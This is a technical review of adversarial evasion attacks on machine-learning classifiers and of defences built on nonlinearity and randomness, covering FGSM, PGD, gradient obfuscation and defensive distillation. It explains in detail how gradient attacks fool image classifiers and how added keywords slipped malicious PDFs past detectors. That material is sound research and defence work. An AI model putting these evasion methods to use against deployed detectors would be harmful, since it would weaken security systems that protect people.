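# Nonlinearity and Randomness as Defences Against Adversarial Evasion of Classifiers

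## What evasion is, and what "linear" and "random" mean for a classifier

Adversarial evasion means changing an input to a trained machine-learning model so that the model gives the wrong answer. The input may be a photograph, an email, a sound recording or a computer program. Most of the research concerns photographs, because small changes to pixel values can change the model's label for a picture without changing how it looks to a person. Evasion happens at test time, after training. Poisoning is a different attack, in which someone tampers with the training data or the model itself.

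The problem is older than deep learning. In *Wild Patterns*, a 2018 history of the field, Biggio and Roli trace it to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam message past a filter and leave it readable. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio, working in separate groups, used gradients in 2013 to find such changes automatically, for neural networks as well as simpler models.

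Researchers have since proposed many defences. Two recurring ones are making the model less linear and making its behaviour random. "Linear" and "random" each have several meanings, and people who disagree about whether linearity makes a model more vulnerable are often talking about different properties.

### The classifier and its input gradient

A classifier maps an input x, which for an image is a list of pixel values, to one of a fixed set of labels. A neural network computes a score, or logit, for each label and chooses the label with the highest. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce a loss L(θ, x, y), which is low when the network gives high probability to the correct label y. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of that probability. An attacker instead holds the weights fixed and looks at how the loss changes with the pixels. The input gradient, $\nabla_x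 L$, gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *The Robustness of Deep Networks*, describe a toy problem that shows how this goes wrong. Each image has one white stripe on black, and the task is to tell vertical stripes from horizontal ones. Every pixel is also shifted by the same tiny amount, brighter in vertical images and darker in horizontal ones. In a four-by-four grid with black at 0, white at 1 and a shift of 0.01, the pixels add up to 4.16 in a vertical image and 3.84 in a horizontal one, whichever row or column the stripe is in. So a classifier can add up the pixels, subtract 4, answer "vertical" if the result is positive, and never make a mistake.

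It also ignores the stripe. Subtracting 0.02 from every pixel of a vertical image lowers the score from 0.16 to −0.16, which changes the label to "horizontal" even though the stripe still plainly runs from top to bottom. For two classes and score s, the cross-entropy loss on a vertical image is $\log(1+e^{-s})$, so the change raises the loss from 0.62 to 0.78, past the 0.69 at which the label flips. The input gradient has the same negative value at all sixteen pixels, so the attacker can see from it that darkening every pixel will raise the loss.

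### Budgets, PGD and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within a stated limit, so that the classifier gets it wrong. The limit is called the perturbation budget, ε, and must be stated together with the norm used to measure the change. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no pixel may change by more than ε. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, so a few pixels can change a lot if the rest hardly change. The change to the striped image has size 0.02 in ℓ∞ and 0.08 in ℓ2. On CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, a common ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, which lets each pixel value go up or down by as much as 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

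A small norm is a rough stand-in for "a person would still give the same label". In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that such budgets are a poor match for real threats (someone disguising malware has to keep it working, but has no reason to keep the change small). They defend the practice on the grounds that a model that fails under these limits will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too.

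Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. The pixel-summing classifier has perfect ordinary accuracy, but its robust accuracy is 100% for any ℓ∞ budget below 0.01 and 0% for any above it. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against attack strength because a model that is more accurate without an attack may be less accurate under a weak one.

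Researchers usually can't compute a deep network's true robust accuracy, because they would have to find the worst point within the budget around every test image. Instead, they run an attack and count the images the network still classifies correctly. The measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true one, and a weak attack overestimates it.

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts at a random point within the budget and computes the input gradient there. Under the ℓ∞ norm it then moves every pixel by a fixed step α in whichever direction raises the loss, and clips any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value. Then it does the same again from the new point:

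$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y))\big)$$

Here Π is the clipping step, which returns the image to the allowed region. Attackers run from a few steps to a thousand or more, often from several starting points. One step is enough against the pixel-summing classifier, because its gradient points the same way everywhere. In a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes, so PGD recomputes it at every step.

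Adversarial training puts the same attack inside the training loop. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this affordable with a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel by the full ε at once. They trained on an even mixture of clean and altered images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the general form:

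$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the examples PGD finds. Because the weights keep changing, the attack has to run again on every batch of images, and each PGD step requires another backward pass through the network.

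### Who the attacker is

A white-box attacker knows the model, its weights and the defence. If the defence is random, the usual rule is that the attacker knows the distribution from which it draws its random numbers but not the draws themselves (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*).

A query-based attacker sees only the model's outputs for the inputs submitted. NIST divides these attacks by whether the model returns confidence scores or only a label. If it returns scores, the attacker can estimate a gradient from how they change between queries. If it returns only a label, the attacker has to trace the boundary where the label changes by trial and error. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than a thousand queries.

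A transfer attacker trains a substitute model on similar data, sometimes labelled with the target's own answers, then runs a white-box attack on the substitute and submits the results to the target. This often works because different models tend to misclassify the same altered images.

Carlini and colleagues point out that robustness to a white-box attacker implies robustness to weaker attackers, but that the reverse does not hold. If a query attack beats a white-box attack in an experiment, the white-box attack was probably a bad one. A common cause is gradient obfuscation, in which a defence makes gradients useless but does not remove the adversarial examples.

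That possibility is the main reason to insist on adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence they face. A defence is robust only if no attack within the budget works. Off-the-shelf attacks come with settings that suited earlier defences, so their failure against a new one may show only that they need adjusting. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) argue in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence calls for its own loss function and tuning. A defence's score therefore depends partly on the skill of whoever tested it.

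Real attackers may seldom be this well informed. NIST describes a case in which people evaded a commercial detector of phishing pages by cropping, masking and blurring images, without using gradients. But a defence that works only while attackers are ignorant of it is much weaker than one that works even when they know about it. Security engineers have long followed Kerckhoffs' principle, that a system should stay secure when everything about it is public except a small, replaceable secret such as a key. Carlini and colleagues count random numbers drawn afresh for each prediction as a legitimate secret of this kind. A single random vector added to every output would not qualify, because an attacker could recover it by subtraction.

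### What "linear" can mean

In the simplest sense, a linear model's score is a weighted sum of its inputs, $w^\top x + b$. The pixel-summing classifier is linear in this sense, with every weight equal to 1.

Deep networks consist largely of weighted sums. A typical layer computes weighted sums and passes each through a simple function such as the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is piecewise linear. The whole network is exactly a weighted sum as long as the same units stay above zero, and the weights change when a unit switches on or off. Goodfellow and colleagues, who blamed adversarial examples on networks being "too linear", observed that designers choose ReLUs and similar parts because nearly linear behaviour makes networks easier to train.

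The remaining usage concerns the loss, and only in the neighbourhood of the data. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure it by the largest gap, within the budget, between the loss and its tangent at x:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big|L(x+\delta)-L(x)-\delta^\top\nabla_x L(x)\big|$$

A value of zero means that the gradient at x predicts the loss perfectly everywhere the attacker can go, though a linear loss can still be very steep. A related measure is curvature, the rate at which the input gradient changes, given by the eigenvalues of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels). *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) notes that the logits of a ReLU network have zero second derivatives at almost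 any single point, because the network is linear within each piece. The paper therefore compares gradients a small, finite distance apart, so that the measurement includes the bends between pieces.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say outright that linearity of the loss is good for robustness, contrary to the "too linear" hypothesis. That looks like a flat contradiction, and largely it isn't one. The stripes show why. No weighted sum can recognise a stripe's orientation, since the four vertical stripes laid over one another cover the same grid as the four horizontal ones, and any weighted sum has the same average over both sets. Eight ReLU units can do it:

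$$s = \sum_{\text{columns}} \mathrm{ReLU}(\text{column sum} - 2)\; -\; \sum_{\text{rows}} \mathrm{ReLU}(\text{row sum} - 2)$$

The stripe detector scores a vertical image 2.04 and a horizontal one −1.96, and an attacker must change pixels by 0.49, about half the distance from black to white, to flip the label. As a function over all images, the detector is less linear than the pixel sum. But near a vertical image, with a budget of 0.02, its loss is more linear, with a γ of about 0.0003 compared with about 0.013 for the pixel sum. This hand-built example is not evidence about trained networks, but it shows that "nonlinear models resist better" and "a linear loss goes with robustness" can both be true of the same classifier.

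Part of the dispute over the linear explanation is factual. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its FGSM version lie on different linear pieces of a network, and that the path between them crosses more pieces than a path in a random direction. The paper treats this as refuting the assumption behind the linear explanation. However, the number of pieces doesn't measure how sharply the network bends between them, so the network might still be close to linear along a path that crosses many pieces.

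### Where randomness enters

*On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2021) defines a randomised classifier as one whose output is a random variable, so the same image submitted twice may get different labels. The classifier's output for an input $x$ can be written $f_r(x)$, where $r$ stands for the random numbers used to produce a particular answer.

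A classifier can use those random numbers to alter its input, for instance by adding noise or by hiding randomly chosen pixels, as in *ME-Net* (2019). It can also use them to alter its internal activations. In *Stochastic Local Winner-Takes-All Networks Enable Profound Adversarial Robustness* (2021), units compete in small blocks and the network picks each winner at random, so the same image can take a different route on each pass. Other classifiers randomize their weights, which *Adv-BNN* (2018) draws from a learned distribution at prediction time. The defender can also choose the model itself at random. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) studies mixtures, in which the defender keeps a finite set of classifiers, assigns each a probability, and draws one to answer.

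Wherever the randomness sits, a defender must also decide how many draws go into an answer. A single-draw classifier uses one. An averaged classifier takes the mean of the scores over many draws,

$$\bar f(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_{r_i}(x),$$

or a majority vote over the labels. ME-Net has both versions, one answering from a single mask and the other from a vote over ten, while Adv-BNN averages ten to twenty passes. *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* (2022) treats the number of draws as a variable to study in its own right. With enough draws the average barely fluctuates, and the classifier is random in name only. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) takes the last step and fixes the draws in advance, after which the vote is an ordinary deterministic function.

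The two designs can have very different error rates on the same altered image. Suppose there are two classes and 60% of independent draws misclassify the image. A single-draw classifier errs 60% of the time, and a vote over 101 draws errs about 98% of the time. For an image that only 40% of draws misclassify, the single-draw classifier errs 40% of the time and the vote about 2%. An attacker who can submit that image ten times and needs to succeed only once will get past the single-draw classifier more than 99% of the time.

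## The linear explanation of adversarial examples, 2013 to 2016

In 2013 researchers held two opposite views of nonlinearity. Spam and malware researchers hoped it would protect classifiers, because the attacks they knew of targeted linear models. In image recognition, researchers had just discovered that deep networks fail on imperceptibly altered pictures, and some blamed nonlinearity. A year later a third view appeared, that networks fail because they are not nonlinear enough.

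### Malware detectors and the hope placed in nonlinearity

A spammer can evade a linear filter by altering only the words with the largest weights. Biggio and Roli recount that defenders knew this long before 2010 and tried training filters with more even weights, so that the spammer would have to change more words. Nonlinear classifiers seemed even safer. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov attacked a detector of malicious PDF files that they had built themselves, and the most aggressive strategy they could think of got only 0.025% of the malicious files through. They had no rigorous explanation for this, but guessed that the detector's nonlinear transformation was too hard to invert.

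The detector was a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. It used a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, so it scored a file by a weighted sum of its similarities to training files, with similarity falling off as $\exp(-\gamma\|x-x_i\|^2)$. This scoring function is nonlinear but smooth, so an attacker can follow its gradient without having to invert it.

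In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, online copy dated 2017), Biggio, Corona and colleagues, including Šrndić and Laskov, attacked classifiers that detect malicious PDFs. They described each PDF by how often each of about a hundred keywords occurred in it. The attacker could add keywords but not remove any, since removing objects tends to corrupt the file. Five to ten additions nearly always got a malicious file past a linear SVM. The gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere, so the attack kept adding the keyword with the most favourable weight.

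The RBF SVM held out longer, and a neural network with sigmoid units seemed much more robust than either. But the network owed much of its apparent strength to flat regions. A sigmoid output g contributes a factor g(1 − g) to the gradient, which is close to zero when the network is very sure of its answer, so the attack stalled after a few steps on most files. Biggio and colleagues then changed what the attacker minimises, from the score g(x) alone to

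$$g(x)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i} k\Big(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\Big),$$

where the $x_i$ are known harmless files and k measures similarity to them. The added term pulls the malicious file towards harmless ones even where the classifier's own gradient gives no help. It made attacks on the linear SVM slightly worse, because it took them off the direct path. Against the neural network it made a large difference, and against an RBF SVM with a narrow kernel it also raised the evasion rate clearly. This was an early case of gradient obfuscation, though nobody had designed it as a defence.

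Biggio and Roli later said that the 2013 hypothesis about nonlinear classifiers was wrong, because the original attack suited linear models and was too simple for nonlinear ones. Šrndić and Laskov themselves went on to use the gradient attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable.

### Pockets in the image space

The image-recognition work began with a different question, which was how stable a deep network's answers are. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took an image x and a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r, in Euclidean length, that makes the network classify the image as l while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. They could not solve this exactly, so they minimised $c\|r\| + L(x+r, l)$ with a standard optimiser and searched over the constant c. The method found changes that were very hard to see, and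 it succeeded on every image they tried, including photographs classified by AlexNet, the network that had made deep learning famous the year before.

Their explanation was tentative. They described a network's output as a highly nonlinear function of its input, and pictured adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling almost never hits but that lie close to almost every image, just as rational numbers lie close to every real number. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, illustrate the analogy with a classifier for real numbers that labels positive irrationals and negative rationals "positive". It is never wrong on randomly drawn numbers, since almost all numbers are irrational, but misclassified rationals lie arbitrarily close to every one of them. Tanay and Griffin note that the analogy doesn't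 explain why training would produce such a strange rule.

Szegedy and colleagues' own measurements already fitted the extreme-nonlinearity explanation badly, because it can't account for the fragility of a purely linear classifier. On MNIST, a set of 28-by-28 images of handwritten digits, they recorded the average change per pixel (as a root mean square, with pixel values from 0 to 1) that brought accuracy down to zero. It was 0.062 for the linear classifier, and 0.058 and 0.065 for two sigmoid networks with two hidden layers. The hidden layers cut the ordinary test error from 7.4% to about 1.6% but left the fragility roughly unchanged.

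The changes also transferred between models. Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on separate halves of the MNIST training data, made adversarial examples for one network, enlarged the changes to 0.1 per pixel and tested the resulting images on a network trained on the other half. That network misclassified between 22% and 50% of them, compared with less than 3% for random noise of the same size. This transfer would be unexpected if adversarial examples lay in isolated pockets of each network's decision rule, because one network's pockets should not line up with another's.

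Another part of the paper points towards linearity, at least in hindsight. Szegedy and colleagues bounded how much each layer of AlexNet can magnify a difference between two inputs. A ReLU never pushes two inputs further apart, so each layer's bound is the most its weight matrix can stretch a difference, which depends only on the linear part of the layer. The product of the eight bounds is about 790,000. They rightly warn that a large bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist. An actual change to an input rarely gets the maximum stretch at every layer.

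### The linear argument

Goodfellow and colleagues started with the linear classifier, where the mathematics takes two lines. Let the score be $w^\top x$ and let the attacker add a change η with no entry larger than ε. The score moves by $w^\top\eta=\sum_i w_i\eta_i$. Each term is largest when $\eta_i$ has the full size ε and the same sign as $w_i$, so the best change is $\eta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, and

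$$w^\top\eta=\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|=\varepsilon m n,$$

where n is the number of inputs and m the average size of a weight. The limit on each pixel stays at ε however many pixels there are, while the shift in the score grows in proportion to n. Many changes, each too small to notice, add up.

If ε = 8/255 and every weight has size 0.01, the score can move by about 0.96 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 inputs. It can move by about 47 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, which has 150,528 inputs.

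Random noise has a much smaller effect. Suppose each input goes up or down by ε at random. The terms $w_i\eta_i$ are then +εm or −εm with equal probability and mostly cancel. Their sum has mean zero and standard deviation $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$, which is about 0.017 for the small image and 0.12 for the large one. The chosen direction therefore changes the sum $\sqrt n$ times as much as typical noise of the same size per pixel, or 55 and 388 times as much in the two cases. This explains, without any pockets, the most puzzling part of the 2013 findings, which is that networks are robust to noise yet fail under much smaller deliberate changes.

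The calculation does not show whether 0.96 or 47 is a large change, because that depends on the size of the original score. Tanay and Griffin started from this point in the objection they raised two years later.

### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network has no single weight vector. Goodfellow and colleagues guessed that it nevertheless behaves almost linearly over small distances, because its parts are themselves close to linear. (Even sigmoid networks, they point out, need careful tuning to keep their units in the middle of the curve, where it is nearly straight.) If so, the tangent to the loss should be a good guide:

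$$L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\approx L(\theta,x,y)+\eta^\top\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y).$$

The right-hand side is linear in η, so the earlier argument applies with the input gradient in place of w, and the best change is

$$\eta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

This is the fast gradient sign method. It needs only one backward pass per image, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had to run an optimiser for each one. Because two-class logistic regression is linear, the method finds exactly the worst change the budget allows for it. A logistic regression model that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had a 99% error rate on images changed this way.

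The method also tests the guess behind it. If networks were highly nonlinear near the data, a full-size step along the tangent should often fail to fool them. Goodfellow and colleagues reported these error rates on MNIST with ε = 0.25. A maxout network, the main model in the paper, has units that output the largest of several weighted sums, so it is piecewise linear. Confidence means the average probability the model assigned to its wrong answers.

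| Model | Error under attack | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (softmax) classifier | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Maxout, trained with random ±ε noise | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Maxout, trained with uniform noise up to ε | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| Ensemble of twelve maxout networks | 91.1% | not given |
| Shallow RBF network | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Maxout, adversarially trained | 17.9% | 81.4% |

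A budget of 0.25 is large, and the changes are easy to see. Goodfellow and colleagues justify it by pointing out that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or no ink, and that people can easily read the altered digits. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network had an error rate of 87% with a budget of 0.1 (after preprocessing that changed the pixel scale). They also show that GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time, can change its answer on a photograph from the large ImageNet collection when the pixels change by about the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

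They also moved single images along the attack direction by varying ε. The scores for the ten digits were visibly piecewise linear in ε, and once the classification became wrong, it stayed wrong over a wide range of ε. The misclassified region is therefore broad, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples are scattered through the input space like the rational numbers among the reals.

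### Noise and averaging as controls

The table shows that neither adding noise during training nor averaging over several networks removes adversarial examples. Either ought to have removed them if they were quirks of one particular network.

Training on noisy images is a poor defence against the attack. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and $\sqrt{784}=28$, so the attack shifts a linear score about 28 times as far as typical random-sign noise with the same per-pixel limit. Noisy training images therefore almost never include anything like the attack. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the expected dot product of zero-mean noise with any fixed direction is zero, and that some noisy images are easier to classify than the clean ones.

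For the ensemble, they trained twelve maxout networks that differed in their random starting weights, the order of the training data and the units randomly dropped during training. An attack on the whole ensemble produced the 91.1% error rate in the table. An attack designed against only one of the twelve networks still gave the ensemble an error rate of 87.9%. Networks trained on the same task evidently end up with similar gradients, so averaging leaves most of the shared direction in place.

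Both controls use randomness only during training. The trained models are deterministic, so these results provide little evidence about a classifier that draws new random numbers for every prediction.

### From "too linear" to "more nonlinear models resist"

The argument so far shows that a linear model can be fragile, but it doesn't follow that a less linear one is robust. Goodfellow and colleagues come close to saying it does. They claim in their introduction that switching to nonlinear families such as RBF networks can significantly reduce vulnerability, and describe a tension between models that are easy to train and models that use nonlinear effects to resist attack. I think the claim about reduced vulnerability rests almost entirely on one row of the table.

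An RBF network recognises a digit by the image's distance from a learned centre. The probability it gives to "this is a 4" is high near the centre for 4s and falls towards zero everywhere else. Each digit has its own probability, so all ten can be close to zero at once. This is why the table shows an average confidence of only 1.2% in the network's mistakes on altered digits, against 60.6% on clean images, even though it got 55.4% of the altered digits wrong. The paper doesn't give this network's error rate on clean images, so we can't tell how many of the mistakes the attack caused.

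Such a network is resistant only in a loose sense, because it fails to identify the digit more than half the time. It does signal well that something is wrong, which would be useful in a system that can withhold an answer. The same pattern appears with images of pure random noise. The maxout network assigned a probability above one half to a digit in 98% of them, the linear classifier in 60%, and the RBF network in none.

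Even the RBF network's low confidence on its mistakes was measured against a weak attack. The attack took a single step in a direction chosen to raise the loss on the true label. For an RBF network, that mostly moves the image away from the true digit's centre, without steering it towards the centre of a wrong digit. An attacker who wants a confident mistake would take many small steps towards another digit. Biggio and colleagues had already shown that pulling a sample towards the other class can help it evade an RBF classifier.

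Shallow RBF networks also generalise poorly, because their units respond only near particular points and are not robust to ordinary variation between images. Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper versions and other models with quadratic units, but every one that was nonlinear enough to resist the attack had a high training error. They blamed the optimisation methods of the day. In 2014 nobody had an accurate network that resisted attack by being more nonlinear, though later researchers returned to RBF defences.

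The best result in the table came from a maxout network built from the same piecewise linear parts as the one that failed. Adversarial training, with a larger network, reduced the error under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. That figure overstates the network's robustness, since the test used the same attack as the training. Still, changing the training reduced the error more than changing the type of model did.

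Goodfellow and colleagues argue soundly that some nonlinearity is necessary. A linear score cannot stay constant around each training image and also differ from one image to another, whereas a network with a hidden layer can. But this argument only shows that a model must be able to be flat near the data, and a function that is flat there is also linear there. They close by calling for models that are "more locally stable", which describes the goal better than "more nonlinear". Measurements from 2018 onwards found that robust networks tend to have a more linear loss around the data.

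### The boundary-tilting objection

Tanay and Griffin accept that linear classifiers can have adversarial examples but deny that linearity and high dimension explain them. Their first objection is that the shift εmn grows with the number of inputs n, but the clean score $w^\top x$ is also a sum over n inputs. If weights and pixels keep the same distribution, the score grows as well, and the ratio between the two stays constant.

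To check, they trained linear SVMs to tell 3s from 7s at the usual 28 × 28 pixels and again on images enlarged to 200 × 200, with a little noise added in both cases. Both classifiers had a 2.7% error rate. To get 99% of the test digits misclassified, the attacker needed a change of Euclidean length 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. That is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the classifier was no easier to fool with fifty times as many inputs.

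They also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM learns to ignore the left half and weight all pixels in the right half equally. To change the classification, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, which would make the image ambiguous to a person as well.

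They attribute adversarial examples instead to the angle of the boundary. Real images vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. Tilting a flat boundary along a direction in which the data barely vary leaves nearly every image on its original side, but brings the boundary much closer to all of them. They give a formula for normally distributed data. If the variance in one direction is a millionth of that in the other, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2% of the points, while the typical distance from a point to the boundary falls to about a sixth of what it was. Test accuracy can't reveal this because test images barely vary in that direction, but an attacker can move an image along it.

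Overfitting can tilt a boundary. Tanay and Griffin trained the SVM on 3s and 7s with different strengths of regularisation, the penalty that stops it fitting every training image exactly, and measured the angle between its weight vector and the line joining the average 3 to the average 7. With strong regularisation the angle was about 4 degrees, and the change needed to fool the classifier was plainly visible and resembled a blend of the two digits. With weak regularisation the classifier overfitted, the angle was about 83 degrees, and the change was faint and noise-like, much like those that fool deep networks on photographs. From how the changes look, they inferred by analogy that deep networks have a nonlinear version of the same problem, but they offer no experiment on a deep network to support this.

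### What survives of the linear explanation

The enlarged digits show that more pixels do not always mean more vulnerability. The same is true of the pixel-summing classifier for striped images. On a 100-by-100 grid, its margin and the attacker's shift grow at the same rate, so it still fails at a budget of just over 0.01. But enlarging an image only adds copies of existing pixels. If the extra inputs carry no useful evidence and the classifier gives them weight anyway, the attacker's shift keeps growing with n while the margin does not, and Goodfellow and colleagues' claim holds. Giving weight to inputs that hardly matter on clean data is close to what Tanay and Griffin mean by tilting.

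The two accounts are therefore less opposed than they look. Tanay and Griffin themselves say that their account needs no nonlinearity and works with a perfectly flat boundary. They refuted the strong claim that linear behaviour in high dimensions is enough to cause adversarial examples. The weaker claim that a linear model can have adversarial examples when small effects add up still holds, and the tilt of the boundary helps to determine when they will.

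Tanay and Griffin's measure can also rate a classifier as least vulnerable when it is easy to fool. They measure classifiers by their angle from the one that assigns each image to the nearer class average, which they treat as the least vulnerable, though they allow that it can have adversarial examples. For the striped images, the average vertical picture exceeds the average horizontal one by the same 0.02 at every pixel, so the nearest-average classifier is the pixel-summing classifier. Its angle is zero, but a change of just over 0.01 per pixel still fools it.

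Transfer is harder for the overfitting hypothesis to explain, because overfitting reflects accidents of a particular training set, and networks trained on separate data should overfit differently. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether different models make the same mistake. They altered images of digits to fool a maxout network, then gave them to a linear classifier and an RBF network. When the linear classifier and the maxout network were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The RBF network matched the maxout network's wrong digit 54.3% of the time, and choosing at random among the nine wrong digits would give about 11%. This suggests that the maxout network had learned something close to the linear classifier's weights, though the 84.6% figure leaves out images that only one of the two got wrong.

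Tilting without overfitting could still produce adversarial examples that transfer between models, because low-variance directions are a property of the data and different models may rely on the same ones. Tanay and Griffin produced this kind of tilt with a standard preprocessing step called whitening. They rescaled the digits so that every direction had equal variance, then trained a well-regularised linear SVM on the result. It had a test error of only 1.5%, yet a change of length around $10^{-18}$ was enough to flip its answer, because the rescaling had magnified directions in which the original images hardly varied. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectured that adversarial training works by removing this kind of tilt, which would also explain why the changes that fool adversarially trained networks look more like real features of the images.

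## Defences built on stronger nonlinearity, and how they failed, 2016 to 2020

If networks fail because they are too linear, the obvious remedy is to make them less linear. Between 2015 and 2019, researchers tried to do this by pushing units into the flat parts of their response curves, bringing back RBF units, rounding pixel values to discrete levels, and building layers whose output jumps when the input changes slightly. Most reported large gains in robust accuracy.

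Other researchers later attacked most of these designs and found that adversarial examples still existed. The original attacks had missed these examples because they relied on the model's gradient, which the defence had made unreliable. For the RBF designs, the evidence comes from the designers' own tests, which used weak attacks on handwritten digits.

### How a defence can hide its gradient

Gradient obfuscation is easy to produce by accident. For example, multiplying the score of the pixel-summing classifier for striped images by 1,000 makes a vertical image score 160 instead of 0.16. No label changes, since the sign of the score stays the same, and subtracting 0.02 from every pixel still turns "vertical" into "horizontal". But at the original image, the slope of the loss, $\log(1+e^{-s})$, with respect to the score is now about $10^{-70}$, which the single-precision arithmetic used in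 most neural networks rounds to zero. FGSM takes the sign of the gradient, gets zero for every pixel and returns the image unchanged. The measured robust accuracy at a budget of 0.02 therefore rises from 0% to 100%, although the true figure is still 0%.

Athalye and colleagues call gradients "shattered" when they are missing or wrong, either because the defence contains a step with no useful derivative or because of numerical problems. Gradients can also vanish, as in the example above, or become random. Athalye and colleagues found at least one of these effects in seven of the nine defences they examined from a leading 2018 conference.

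In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues studied a defence that passed the classifier's outputs through log(exp(y)). This operation is mathematically equal to y but makes the computed gradients unstable, and removing it broke the defence.

### Distillation and saturation

In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) aimed to make networks smoother, with smaller gradients, rather than less linear. They reasoned that large gradients let small changes to the input have large effects. Their method, defensive distillation, trains one network in the usual way and records the probabilities it gives to every class for each training image. A second network of the same design then learns to reproduce those probabilities instead of the plain labels.

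The nonlinearity comes from the softmax, which turns logits into probabilities. During training, both networks divide their logits by a constant T, called the temperature, before applying the softmax. The second network skips this division at test time. Because it has learned logits large enough to give confident predictions after the division, its probabilities become extreme without it. Suppose there are two classes, T is 20, and the network gives one class a probability of 99% during training. The gap between its two logits must then be about 92, and at test time the other class gets a probability of about $10^{-40}$.

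Papernot and colleagues tested distillation against an attack that picks out a few influential pixels and changes them a lot. Distillation reduced the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. They found that distillation could shrink the gradients by a factor of $10^{30}$, and attributed the lower success rates to this.

This explains why the attack failed, but it is a poor reason to think the network robust. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number does not change any label, as with the striped images. An attacker can recover the slope by dividing the logits by T again or by taking gradients of the logits directly.

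Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner attacked distilled networks in 2016 and 2017 by treating evasion as a general optimisation problem, in which the attacker looks for the smallest change to an input that produces the wrong label. According to *Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks* (de Alfaro, 2018), they showed that distillation protects a network from FGSM and its iterated version but does not make it more resistant to these more general attacks. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) counts distillation as an example of gradient masking, the older and broader name for defences that leave an attacker without useful gradients.

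Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, pursued nonlinearity on purpose. They took their inspiration from the way the branches of nerve cells process signals, and trained networks whose units operate almost entirely in the flat parts of their response curves. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) traces the idea to the linear explanation and gives the penalty that they added to the training loss:

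$$\lambda\sum_i \phi_c(h_i),\qquad \phi_c(z)=\inf_{z':\,\phi'(z')=0}|z-z'|$$

Here $h_i$ is the total input to unit i, φ is the unit's response curve, and $\phi_c$ is the distance from that input to the nearest point where the curve is flat. A ReLU is flat below 0, so the penalty on a positive input is the input itself, and training pushes the unit towards switching off. For a unit that is flat below 0 and above 1, the penalty is greatest at 0.5 and pushes the input towards the nearer of 0 and 1.

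This was a reasonable hope, because a small change in the input to a unit deep in a flat region of its activation function has no effect on the unit's output. The many tiny contributions that add up in the linear argument therefore never reach the next layer. Nayebi and Ganguli reported state-of-the-art results on MNIST against gradient-based attacks, including some that used second derivatives, without any adversarial training.

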